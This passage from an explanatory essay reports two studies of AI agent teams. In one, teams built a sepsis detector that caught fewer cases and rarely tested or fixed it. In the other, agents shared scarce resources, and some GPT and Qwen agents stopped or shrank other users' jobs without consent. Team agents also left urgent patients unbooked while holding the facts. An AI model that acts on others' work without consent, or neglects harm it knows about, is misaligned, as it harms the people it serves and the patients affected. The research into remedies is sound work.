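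The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models weren't always worse in teams, however. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

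Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts. The teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less in the news task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

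In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource, which is closer to the situation in the town. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five models, comparing one coordinator that served everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other. The figures are percentages of the best achievable result, except for the clinic, where they are percentages of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking anyone they displaced.

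| Shared resource | Model | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Researchers' computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Time to test software before a release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Time to test software before a release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
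| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Larger teams were also more passive. When the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

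The clinic results are the most worrying for the town. When the facts were scattered and the Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent eventually had all the facts about the patient's urgency in 80% of cases. Similarly, several of a million agents might know that the residents were freezing without any of them acting on it. When Paliskara and colleagues gave clearer instructions, telling every agent to book urgent patients itself and to act on whatever it learned, the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

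These teams were tiny compared with a million agents, and the agents didn't have to choose between humans and digital minds. But the experiments show that the people who set up a group of agents can do a lot to prevent this kind of neglect. A company that deployed a million agents on a power grid without making any of them responsible for the town would deserve more blame than whichever agent happened to take the 250,000th share.
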